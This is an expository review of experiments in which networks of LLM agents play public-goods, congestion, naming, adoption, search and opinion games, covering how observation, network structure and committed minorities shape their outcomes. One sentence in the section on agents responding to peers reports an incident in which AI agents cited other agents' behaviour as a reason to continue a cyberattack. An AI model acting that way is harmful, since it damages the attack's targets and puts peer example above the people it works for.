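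The other three games involve free-riding or crowding. In the *public-goods* game, each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a pool, which is multiplied by five and shared equally, so each contributed token returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to its contributor. In the *threshold* version, contributions earn nothing until their running total reaches 800, after which the group receives 400 in every remaining round. In *El Farol*, a congestion game, each agent decides whether to go to a bar. An agent who stays home earns 1, and one who goes earns 10 if no more than six agents go and −2 otherwise.

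El Farol fits the second group less neatly than the public-goods games do. The best collective outcome, six at the bar and four at home, is also a Nash equilibrium, because those at the bar would lose by leaving and anyone who joined them would make it crowded and get −2. But it is hard to get ten identical agents to split six and four. If they all stay home after a crowded night, the bar is empty, and if they all then go out, it is crowded again.

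The agents were copies of qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Ilami and Heydari tested 15 setups in each game: seven budgets with the links placed at random, four arrangements of 40 links, and four schedules that released the links early or late. They ran each setup with 12 random seeds, for a total of 1,080 episodes across the six games. Their welfare measure weighted each round 5% less than the one before. The timing of the links had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

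### Averaging and the speed of mixing

Ilami and Heydari use statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model to explain how observation might change behaviour. In every round, each agent replaces its action (or opinion) with a weighted average of the ones it sees, usually including its own, and the weights never change. Wolitzky's *The DeGroot Learning Model* (2022) gives an example with three agents, A, B and C, restated here in tokens. A gives equal weight to all three agents. B gives half its weight to A and half to itself. C gives a quarter to B and three quarters to itself. A starts by contributing 20 tokens and the others contribute nothing.

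| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After one round | 6.67 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| After two rounds | 5.56 | 8.33 | 2.50 |
| Long run | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 |

In the first round, A moves to 20/3 and B to 20/2, or 10. C stays at 0 because it observes only B, which had contributed nothing. In the second round, C moves to a quarter of B's 10, so A's contribution affects C even though C never observed A. The three end up below their starting average of 6.67 because A, the only initial contributor, has a weight of 3/11 in the final result, less than a third.

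The speed of this process depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Here that eigenvalue is ½, so after the first few rounds the remaining differences roughly halve each round. The *spectral gap* is one minus that eigenvalue, and behaviour mixes faster when the gap is larger. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) explains that narrow bridges between groups make the gap small. Two of the networks in the experiment had gaps of 0.40 and 0.07. Under pure averaging, differences would halve about every 1.4 rounds in the first network and about every 9.6 rounds, or half the game, in the second.

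*How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2011) shows that when agents average what they see, segregation slows agreement but the density of the network does not affect its speed. In the small random networks of this experiment, however, the spectral gap was closely correlated with the number of links. Ilami and Heydari therefore compared arrangements only between networks with the same number of links, to separate the effect of rearranging links from that of adding them.

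Their own equation adds a pull from the group feedback:

aₜ₊₁ = ηθ* + (1 − η − κ)aₜ + κMaₜ,

where aₜ lists the agents' actions in round t, M averages the actions that each agent sees, κ is the strength of imitation, and η is the strength of the pull towards a target θ* that depends on the game. Ilami and Heydari draw a simple prediction from it. Observation makes agents behave more alike, which helps if the behaviour that spreads is good for the group and hurts if it is bad.

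The agents did respond to what they saw. Using the logs, Ilami and Heydari compared each change in an agent's action with the previous actions of the agents it could see and of those it could not. In the public-goods game, an agent's next contribution was 0.38 tokens higher when the agents it could see had contributed one more token on average, while the contributions of the others made almost no difference. The response was also positive in four other games. In El Farol it was slightly negative, so agents tended to avoid what their observed peers had just done. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in 2026. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue a cyberattack, though they may already have been inclined to cheat.

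### What more links did

The table gives welfare with no links and with all 90 links. The maximum values follow from the payoffs, and the rank correlation shows whether welfare tended to rise or fall as the number of links increased across all seven budgets.

| Game | No links | 90 links | Maximum | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,053 | +0.89 |
| Sum-guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0 | +0.35 |
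| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | 2,566 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | 12,830 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 2,793 | 5,500–5,800 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | 192 | 125 | 821 | −0.54 |

More observation helped in two of the aligned games and made no reliable difference in the stag hunt, where the agents already coordinated well. It hurt in the other three games. None of the curves was smooth, so these are overall tendencies, and the effect of any single added link may not follow them.

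The public-goods game showed the largest practical effect. Calculated from the welfare figures, contributions were about 13 of each agent's 20 tokens when agents saw nobody and about 6 when they saw everybody. Even 6 is well above the zero that a purely self-interested player would contribute in a single round. This may be partly because the prompt pointed out that the group earns more when contributions are high and did not tell the agent to maximise its own payoff. Huynh and colleagues found that adding such a goal could change contributions drastically, so with a stated goal, contributions in this experiment might start much lower and have less room to fall when agents observe each other.

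The averaging equation does not explain this fall. When every agent sees every other, averaging lowers high contributions exactly as much as it raises low ones, so the group's total does not depend on how strongly agents imitate. Welfare in this game depends only on that total, so the equation predicts the same welfare with full observation as with none, but welfare fell by 41%. Agents must have responded more to low contributions than to high ones, or else seeing other players changed how they approached the game. Ilami and Heydari call their equation a caricature and report that observation mainly spread low contributions in this population, but why it did so is still unexplained.

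In the threshold game, welfare fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, then fell to 2,793 with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps agents coordinate a joint push to the threshold, and that the second effect outweighs the first between 55 and 70 links. Results varied far more between seeds in that middle range, so the recovery could be partly noise. Nor can we tell from welfare alone whether free-riding caused the declines. Contributions add nothing once the group has reached 800, so agents that kept copying generous peers would also lower welfare. A group that never contributed would have scored 2,566, not much less than the groups with full observation did.

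The El Farol groups did badly at every link budget. They scored 192 without links and 125 with all 90. Six agents at the bar every night would have scored 821, and ten agents who always stayed home would have scored 128. The reason may be the agents' negative response to observed peers. If they all avoid the bar after seeing the same crowd, more shared information makes their moves more alike in a game that rewards them for being different.

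### Two clusters and a bridge

Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and arranged them in four ways. In the *regular* graph, every agent sees four others. The *expander* is well mixed, with no separate communities. The other two are a *hub* graph and a *barbell* with five agents in each cluster.

| Graph | Spectral gap | Public goods | Threshold | El Farol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
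| Hub | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Expander | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Regular | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Barbell | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The barbell graph came last in all three games, 13 to 33% below the best graph. In the aligned games, the choice of graph made no significant difference except in the bandit game, where the gap was less than 2%.

Ilami and Heydari argue that slowing the spread of harmful behaviour with a bottleneck doesn't help because behaviour still mixes quickly inside each cluster. Once a few members of a cluster contribute little, the other members see mostly low contributions and follow them. In a well-mixed network, those same agents would also see agents from the rest of the group, whose behaviour might correct the local habit, but in the barbell only one bridge connects the clusters. Ilami and Heydari call this effect local entrenchment.

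The explanation is plausible for the public-goods game, where the barbell is clearly worse than the rest. The other two games support it less well, because the regular graph, which mixes fastest of the four, did almost as badly as the barbell, and the differences between them are about the size of the sampling error or smaller. In the threshold game, 40 links placed at random also did no better than the barbell (3,057 against 3,110). Every agent received the group summary whatever the network, so agents in a cluster always knew the size of the whole pool or crowd, and the bridge limited only their view of individual actions.

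Uneven attention is another possible cause. In the hub graph, most agents see fewer than four others, and in these games seeing less was generally better. That would explain why the hub graph did better than the regular graph in the threshold game and El Farol, though the two did about equally well in the public-goods game. Ilami and Heydari do not claim to have isolated one property. With only four graphs, clustering, community separation and the spectral gap all change together. A cleaner test would give every agent the same number of links and vary only how many of those links cross between the two groups.

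Ilami and Heydari also present the barbell's poor results as a reversal of network reciprocity, the effect in which clusters protect cooperators. The experiment does not test that effect directly, because all ten agents shared one game and none of them could see who earned more.

### Other models and other kinds of information

Ilami and Heydari's central claim is that the game determines whether information helps. They test it by comparing the three aligned games with the other three, and report p = 0.05. Six games can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so this is the probability of a perfect split by chance and the strongest result the comparison could produce. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference. They describe the threshold game as a hybrid, and if they had counted it as aligned, the signs would no longer have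 divided cleanly. El Farol is the only congestion game, and every agent in the study is the same small model, so Ilami and Heydari describe the pattern as a regularity in one population of agents.

Knowing more about a partner's values can help some frontier models and hurt others. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models different amounts of information about the other side's private values. In one game, two copies of a model traded two resources, and each copy knew either how its partner ranked the resources or exactly how much its partner valued each one. When the copies knew exact values instead of rankings, the gains from trade fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna.

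The payoffs, instructions and rules were the same for every model, so the game alone did not determine whether disclosure helped or hurt. Knowing exact values can help an agent find a better trade, but it also shows the agent how far it can push its partner. Erdogan and colleagues found that, under full information, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, more often made counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain but reduced the total. The harm was greater in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew everyone's exact values instead of just their order, buyers and sellers held out for better prices, many worthwhile trades failed, and realised gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. These experiments disclosed values rather than past actions, so they do not replicate the six games, but they show that it is risky to predict the effect of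 disclosure from the payoffs without testing the model that will play.

Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, reach a similar conclusion about games from theory and simulations, without LLM agents. Their players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and a player at level k responds to the mixture of lower levels it believes it faces. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, its belief is proportional to

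pᵏ⁻ʰ f(h),

where p = 1 means that it sees the population as it is, and a smaller p means that it mostly sees players just below its own level.

In a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average, level-0 players average 50 and level-1 players pick 33.3. If the two levels are equally common, a level-2 player with a clear view expects an average of 41.7 and picks 27.8. With p = 0.5, a level-2 player sees the others as more sophisticated than they are, because its restricted view gives level 1 twice the weight of level 0. It therefore expects an average of 38.9 and picks 25.9.

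Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that hiding the wider network raises total effort in games where more sophisticated players try harder and effort by some encourages effort by others. For example, a contest might show entrants only their closest rivals. For coordination games they recommend full visibility, because it brings the players' choices closer together, which agrees with the gain from observation in sum-guessing. The effort result does not carry over to the public-goods game, because the return on a token there is the same whatever others contribute. Higher effort is also not the same as higher welfare. Ilami and Heydari co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent support for the same idea.

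The arrangement of links can also matter in an aligned task, such as collective search. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people look for the highest point on a hidden landscape. Groups did better when fewer steps separated their members in the network. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeats the task on the same eight networks with copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent picked a square on a grid and received up to 100 points. It could see the past choices and scores of three neighbours.

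With the default prompt, the agents started at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Sixteen agents on the same square can learn nothing from one another, and path length had no significant effect on their scores. When He and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to choose their first square at random, each extra step of average path length lowered the group's score by 1.37 points per choice (p = 0.003), compared with an uncertain 0.41 for the default agents. The two estimates differ by only about one standard error if treated as independent, so the evidence that random starts increased the effect of path length is weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

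The benefit of short paths was also small, less than 3 points between the best and worst networks, and it had vanished by the final round, when nearly all the agents had gathered in one area. The agents copied their neighbours far more often than people did. Among the default agents' later choices, 77% fell close to a neighbour's previous one, as did 86% of those made after a random start, compared with 54% for the human groups. Yet agents that copied more did not score much better, which suggests that they often followed a neighbour's position with little regard for its score. The extra sentence in the prompt raised the average score by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between any two of the networks.

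## Coordination games: adopting a product and agreeing on a name

Agents can solve a coordination game just by copying their neighbours, whereas copying a neighbour with little regard for its score helps nobody when agents are searching for the highest point on a landscape. But copying doesn't determine which of the coordination game's several equilibria the group will reach.

Suppose six friends are deciding whether to join a messaging service that costs 4.5. Membership is worth 1 by itself, plus 1 for every other member. There are Nash equilibria where everyone joins and where nobody does. If all six join, each gains 1 + 5 − 4.5 = 1.5, and anyone who left would drop to 0. If nobody joins, everyone gets 0, and anyone who joined alone would lose 3.5.

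Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing between equilibria, a problem economists call equilibrium selection, but the rules can give different answers. One rule selects the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, which here is the one where everyone joins. Another selects the choice that is safer for a player who has no idea what the others will do. If each friend is as likely to join as not, a player expects 2.5 other members and a payoff of 1 + 2.5 − 4.5 = −1, so under this rule it stays out. The equilibrium a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another, which the payoffs don't determine.

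### Predicting how many will join

Economists often describe adoption with a *fulfilled-expectations equilibrium*, which Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro used in a 1985 paper on network effects. In this equilibrium, all players expect the same number of participants, each makes its best choice given that number, and the number who join matches the expectation. Among the six friends, expecting six members or none is self-fulfilling, but expecting three is not, because then nobody would join.

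Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested whether LLM agents form such expectations. Agent i's payoff from participating is

U(θᵢ) = θᵢ + βN − p,

where θᵢ is what participation is worth to that agent alone, N is the number of other participants, β is the strength of the network effect and p is the price. In their small example, six scholars with values from 1 to 6 consider attending a conference, with p = 4.4 and β = 0.5. Scholars 3 to 6 attend. Scholar 3 gains 3 + 0.5 × 3 − 4.4 = 0.1, while scholar 2 would get 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4.4 = −0.4 and stays away.

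The experiment used 50 GPT-5 agents with values from 0 to 49, and β was either 0.25 or 0.75. For each β, Liu and colleagues calculated six prices at which 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 agents should participate. They asked every agent to predict the number of participants and compared the predictions with the calculated number. In the static version, where agents saw no history, they expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones.

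In the other versions, the agents played through all six prices and saw some of the earlier results. Prices rose steadily, fell steadily, swung between extremes before converging on the middle, or started near the middle and swung ever wider. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predictions, which measures the typical error in number of participants and gives large errors extra weight. It includes only the shortest and longest history windows because Liu and colleagues list the windows as 1, 3 and 6 rounds in one place and 1, 7 and 13 in another.

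| Price path | β = 0.25: shortest history | β = 0.25: longest | β = 0.75: shortest history | β = 0.75: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Converging | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Diverging | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |
| Static (no history) | 6.7 | – | 14.0 | – |

A long history brought predictions closer to the calculated level, especially when prices moved in one direction. Predictions were often worse with a single round of history than with none, likely in part because agents stayed too close to the last result. On the converging path, the calculated level goes 0, 50, 10, 40, 20, 30, so repeating the previous number would miss by as much as 50, compared with 10 every time on a steady path.

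The agents may also not have known how the other agents' values were distributed, which they would need to know to calculate the equilibrium. The setup gives each agent its own value, the payoff formula, the price and past participation, but does not mention this distribution. Agents with higher values predicted more participants, which is consistent with using their own values to estimate those of others.

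The benchmark is also flawed, because the calculated levels are correct only if N includes the agent itself. The payoff is defined with N counting only the others, which makes the equilibrium at β = 0.75 three participants lower at every price but the highest. An agent that solved the stated game perfectly would therefore have an error of about 2.7, more than half the error that remained on the steady paths.

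More importantly, this game has only one equilibrium at each price, so the experiment measured how closely agents approached a unique prediction rather than which equilibrium they selected. The equilibrium is unique because each agent's own value is one unit lower than that of the agent before it on the list, while each new participant adds only β, which is less than 1 and so never makes up for the drop. Testing equilibrium selection would have required a stronger network effect. With β = 1.5 and a price of 60, for example, full participation and no participation would both be equilibria.

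### How a group settles on a name

In the naming game, players try to use the same name for something, and any name will do. Every name is therefore an equilibrium with the same payoff, so neither of the rules above can choose between them.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play this game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five interactions but did not mention a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds of play across the group, and the older Llama 2 took longer.

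In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a first match and switched 97.3% of the time after a first mismatch. A letter that is slightly more common produces more matches, and each match leads both agents to repeat it, so its lead grows until the other letters disappear.

With the letters Q and M, M won all 40 runs with both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If chance alone decided which letter got the early lead, each should win equally often. The Claude result is only weak evidence against chance, since fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. But when the agents had no history, none of the four models significantly preferred either letter.

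Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how Llama 3.1 responded to its memory. An agent that had failed to coordinate twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen both at the same rate. Across the likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 50.8% in the first interaction, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. After that, M's growing popularity drove the rest of the shift toward it.

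Testing a single agent can reveal this bias, but only if the test covers the agent's possible memories rather than just an empty one. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted each model's word probabilities for all of them, then used these to simulate groups too large to run practically with live models. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes.

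Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create a preference where there was none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Phi and QwQ agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his", although the individual agents had started with nearly the same preferences.

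In small groups, luck in the first few meetings can still lead the group to agree on the less favoured word. As groups grew, this luck averaged out, until every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. Flint and colleagues explain this through *basins of attraction*. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the group ends up there. Sometimes agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, and sometimes it is stable but a large group with no history starts in the other word's basin.

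Critics have argued that the models may be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data. That could explain why agents try to match each other, but it poorly explains which name wins, since agents still agreed on some names more often than others when Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings.

A more ordinary explanation is the order in which a prompt lists the names. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the game with open-weight models and found that agents agreed with little apparent negotiation when they all saw the same ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth, so some of the coordination had come from the shared order.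 Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so list order cannot explain their result.

### When each agent has fixed neighbours

Random pairing makes it hard for two names to coexist. If a share s of an agent's possible partners use a name, choosing that name earns 100s − 50(1 − s) = 150s − 50 on average, so the best reply is the most common name among those partners. When any two agents can be paired, nearly all agents have the same best reply.

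A fixed network can add equilibria in which the group stays divided. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, two in its own cluster who use M and one across a bridge who uses Q. The agent earns 50 on average from M and would earn 0 from Q, so it keeps using M. The agent across the bridge has the same reason to keep using Q. No agent gains by switching alone, even though the whole group would do better with one name.

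Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found this kind of division among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. They used the eight 16-agent graphs from the landscape search, in which each agent has three neighbours. They compared four well-mixed graphs with four that have more clustering or longer paths. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The table shows how often pairs matched at the end and how many interactions it took for the number of letters in use to stabilise.

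| Graphs | Memory | Final matches | Interactions to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Well mixed | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The 190 in the last row mostly reflects groups that quickly got stuck with several letters, not successful coordination. More letters survived on the clustered graphs at every memory length, and longer memory increased the number on both kinds of graph. The agents' choices fit a rule called *fictitious play*, in which a player assumes that its partners will act as they have in the past and chooses its best response to that. Under this rule, an agent with a long memory keeps counting letters that its neighbours have abandoned. Agents on bridges between clusters matched least often, because they kept receiving different letters from each side.

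Larger simulations suggest that the network's structure affects how quickly agents agree much more than which word they agree on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the four extracted policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. On the sparsest network, where each agent had four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as in a fully connected group. But for 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. Both exceptions came from GPT-4o. Given "she" and "he", for example, fully connected groups almost always chose "she", while the largest groups on the sparsest network always chose "he".

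Fully connected groups of Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old", but they always did in a sparse network where each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, the groups failed again, so agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly. Their networks had no built-in clusters, which may be why local agreements could spread instead of becoming the lasting divisions that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert saw.

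### Overturning a convention

Once a group has agreed on a name, a few agents that always use a different one can sometimes convert everyone else. Researchers call these agents a committed minority, and the smallest number that succeeds is the critical mass. In experiments with people, the critical mass has been around 25% of the group. Ashery and colleagues started each group in full agreement on one name, M or Q, and added agents that always used the other.

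| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

M, the letter that groups tended to settle on, was also harder to displace in the three Llama models. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without any committed agents. The percentages are rough, because each rests on ten runs or fewer and the Llama 3 agents played in a larger group with a shorter memory. Still, LLM agents clearly have no single threshold, even within one model, because the threshold depends on which convention is being displaced.

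The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro and colleagues studied a network of 10,000 agents in which a few had far more links than the rest. They found a median critical mass of 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, and the least-connected half had about 4. If every link is equally likely to be used, an agent in the first group takes part in more than twelve times as many interactions as one in the second, which gives it more chances to promote its word.

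Tests on fully connected groups can therefore make a convention look more stable than it is. Even with random placement, three of the four models were generally easier to convert on sparse networks, at least when the established word was the weaker one. Llama was again an exception, since its stronger words were hardest to displace on the sparsest network.

### Sharing out a correction

Players can also coordinate without all making the same choice. In *Group Binary Search*, a version of the sum-guessing game described earlier, many combinations of numbers add up to the hidden target, and the players must settle on one without talking. Suppose three players' guesses add up to 30 more than the target. If each subtracts 30, the total falls by 90 and ends up 60 too low. They could each subtract 10, or one could subtract 30 while the others keep their numbers, but they can't tell from the feedback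 which to do.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared LLM groups with existing data from human groups of 2 to 17 players. Each session had ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half of the games, players learned how far off the total was, and in the other half they learned only whether it was too high or too low.

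In groups of two or three, people needed 4.3 rounds on average when they knew the size of the error and 9.3 when they knew only its direction. Groups made up of a single model needed 5.0 to 11.3 rounds with the size and 6.7 to 9.0 without it. The LLM groups were therefore faster than people when given only the direction, but gained little from also being given the size. In the largest groups, when feedback included the size, people averaged 11.1 rounds and the models 11.6 to 15, and some models never found the target.

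People and models differed most in how they reacted to an error in the group's total. Human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while LLM groups corrected about 139% and overshot. A steady overshoot of 39% would still bring the total closer to the target each time, so overshooting probably isn't the whole problem. LLM agents also kept changing their numbers when the total was close to the target. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer people to coordinate. No LLM agent did this. People also got faster from one game to the next, while most LLM groups did not.

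Mixing different models didn't help, nor did advising them in the prompt to adopt consistent roles, but training did change their behaviour. Maini and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for keeping its number when it gave a sensible reason, and its chance of keeping the number rose from almost 0 to almost 100%. Groups of models taken from the middle of that training often solved the most games. Groups tend to overshoot when every model changes its number, and they can't correct anything when none does.

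### What a designer can change

In the naming game, the winning name usually depends on a bias from training that a designer cannot easily edit. But the designer can choose the model and the labels, and can measure the bias in advance by testing the model on its possible memories. If any name will do, showing all agents the same list in the same order is an easy way to speed up agreement. A researcher who wants to know whether agents can reach agreement by themselves should shuffle the list.

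A designer could choose a convention more directly by giving the agents a history in which they had already agreed on it. When Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, the group normally kept using it. This works only if the convention is stable for the model being used. Passaro and colleagues found 15 test conditions, all with Llama, in which the group dropped its starting word with no opposition, and changing the network did not prevent it. In the adoption game, history can improve or worsen predictions, depending on how much of it agents see and how prices have moved.

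The graph rarely changed which name won, so it is a poor tool for choosing the winner, but it does affect whether the group stays divided and how easily someone can convert the group. This matters most on a platform where agents have different owners, because the operator cannot choose their models or write their prompts but may control who meets whom. Limiting how many partners an agent can have would remove the positions from which a small minority is most effective, though most of the models tested would also take longer to agree on a sparser network.

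## Opinion games in which agents choose their neighbours

In the naming game, an agent prefers a name only because other agents use it. Opinion games model situations such as political discussion, where people usually start with their own views and choose whom to listen to. Each player has a fixed private view and a stated opinion that it can adjust. In some versions the network also changes, because each player keeps relinking to players whose current stated opinions are close to its own private view.

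### The cost of disagreeing and the cost of giving way

Most of this work builds on a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which adds a permanent pull towards each agent's private view to DeGroot averaging. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, turned the model into a game by showing that each round of averaging minimises a cost. In the form that later papers use, an agent i with K neighbours, private view sᵢ and stated opinion zᵢ pays

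Cᵢ = Σⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² + ρᵢK(zᵢ − sᵢ)².

The sum over neighbours is the agent's cost of disagreeing with them. The other term is the cost of departing from its own view, weighted by its stubbornness ρᵢ. The agent's payoff is the negative of its total cost.

If the agent raises zᵢ slightly, its cost changes at the rate 2Σⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ) + 2ρᵢK(zᵢ − sᵢ). The cost is lowest where this rate is zero, which gives the best response:

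zᵢ = (Σⱼzⱼ + ρᵢKsᵢ) / (K(1 + ρᵢ)).

Suppose an agent has a private view of −0.4, a stubbornness of 0.5, and two neighbours who state opinions of 0.2 and 0.6. Its best response is to state (0.8 − 0.4)/3, or about 0.13, at a cost of 0.51. Stating its private view would cost 1.36, and matching its neighbours' average of 0.4 would cost 0.72.

On a fixed network where everyone gives some weight to their own view, repeated best responses lead to a single Nash equilibrium. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (2025) restates this result and extends the game to several linked topics.

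The total cost at equilibrium is usually slightly higher than it could be. Suppose three agents in a line have private views 0, 0.5 and 1, and every squared term in their costs has a weight of 1. In equilibrium the end agents state 0.25 and 0.75, and the total cost is 3/8. A planner would move them further in, to 1/3 and 2/3, for a total of 1/3. The end agents don't move that far because they ignore the reduction in the middle agent's cost. Because these are costs rather than payoffs, the price of anarchy is the equilibrium total divided by the planner's total, which here is (3/8)/(1/3) = 9/8. Bindel and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most 9/8 in any network with two-way links.

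One-way links remove that limit. Suppose many followers with private view 0 all read one celebrity, who has private view 1 and reads nobody. Each follower states 0.5 and has a cost of 0.5, so the total cost grows with the number of followers, although the celebrity could reduce it to 1 by stating 0. If the celebrity read even one follower, it would state 2/3 and each follower would state 1/3, which would cut each follower's cost by more than half.

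### Letting the network move

In *Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala (2013) let the links depend on the agents' opinions. Each agent links to the K others whose stated opinions are closest to its own private view, then chooses which opinion to state. Each link runs one way, from the agent that reads an opinion to the agent that stated it.

This small change can remove the equilibrium in which every agent settles on one definite statement. Suppose three agents have private views 0, 0.5 and 1, a stubbornness of 1 and one link each. If the middle agent links to the left one, the best responses are 1/6, 1/3 and 2/3. But 2/3 is closer than 1/6 to the middle agent's private view, so it relinks to the right. The situation is then mirrored, so it relinks to the left.

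Equilibria in which agents randomise still exist, and Bhawalkar and colleagues bounded their inefficiency. If stubbornness, ρ, is above 1, the price of anarchy stays below a constant (12 for ρ = 2) however many links each agent has. If ρ is below 1, the price of anarchy is at least 1/ρ² (4 for ρ = 0.5), because agents hold their opinions weakly enough to be drawn to the wrong neighbours.

These agents state the opinion that minimises their cost, but they relink by a fixed rule, which does not always give them the neighbours that would minimise it. For example, an agent with a private view of 0, a stubbornness of 0.5 and two links, whose nearest peers state −0.3 and 0.3, minimises its cost by stating 0, and that cost is 0.18. If it linked instead to two peers who both state 0.4, it could lower its cost to 0.11.

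### Numerical agents and language models on one network

In *Agent-based Modeling*, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents into this game alongside numerical agents that use the best-response formula. They scored 5,199 Reddit comments about gun control or abortion on a scale from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour), and drew 50 private views for each topic. Stubbornness ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. After every round, each of the 50 agents relinked to the five peers whose latest statements were nearest its private view.

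The LLM agents ran on Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14.7 billion parameters. Each had a written persona and an opening text that expressed its private view. In each round it read its neighbours' messages, its opening text and its own last record, then wrote its reasoning, an opinion and a note to remember. A separate scoring model converted the opinion into a number. Jiang and colleagues tested nine mixtures of the two kinds of agent on both topics. They ran each combination from ten random, ten small-world and ten scale-free starting graphs, for 540 runs in total.

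The table shows where the groups ended up, averaged over both topics. The two middle columns add up to the price of anarchy.

| LLM agents (of 50) | Price of anarchy | From disagreement | From leaving own view | Variance of stated opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.56 | 3.14 | 2.42 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 5.25 | 3.61 | 1.64 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 2.18 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

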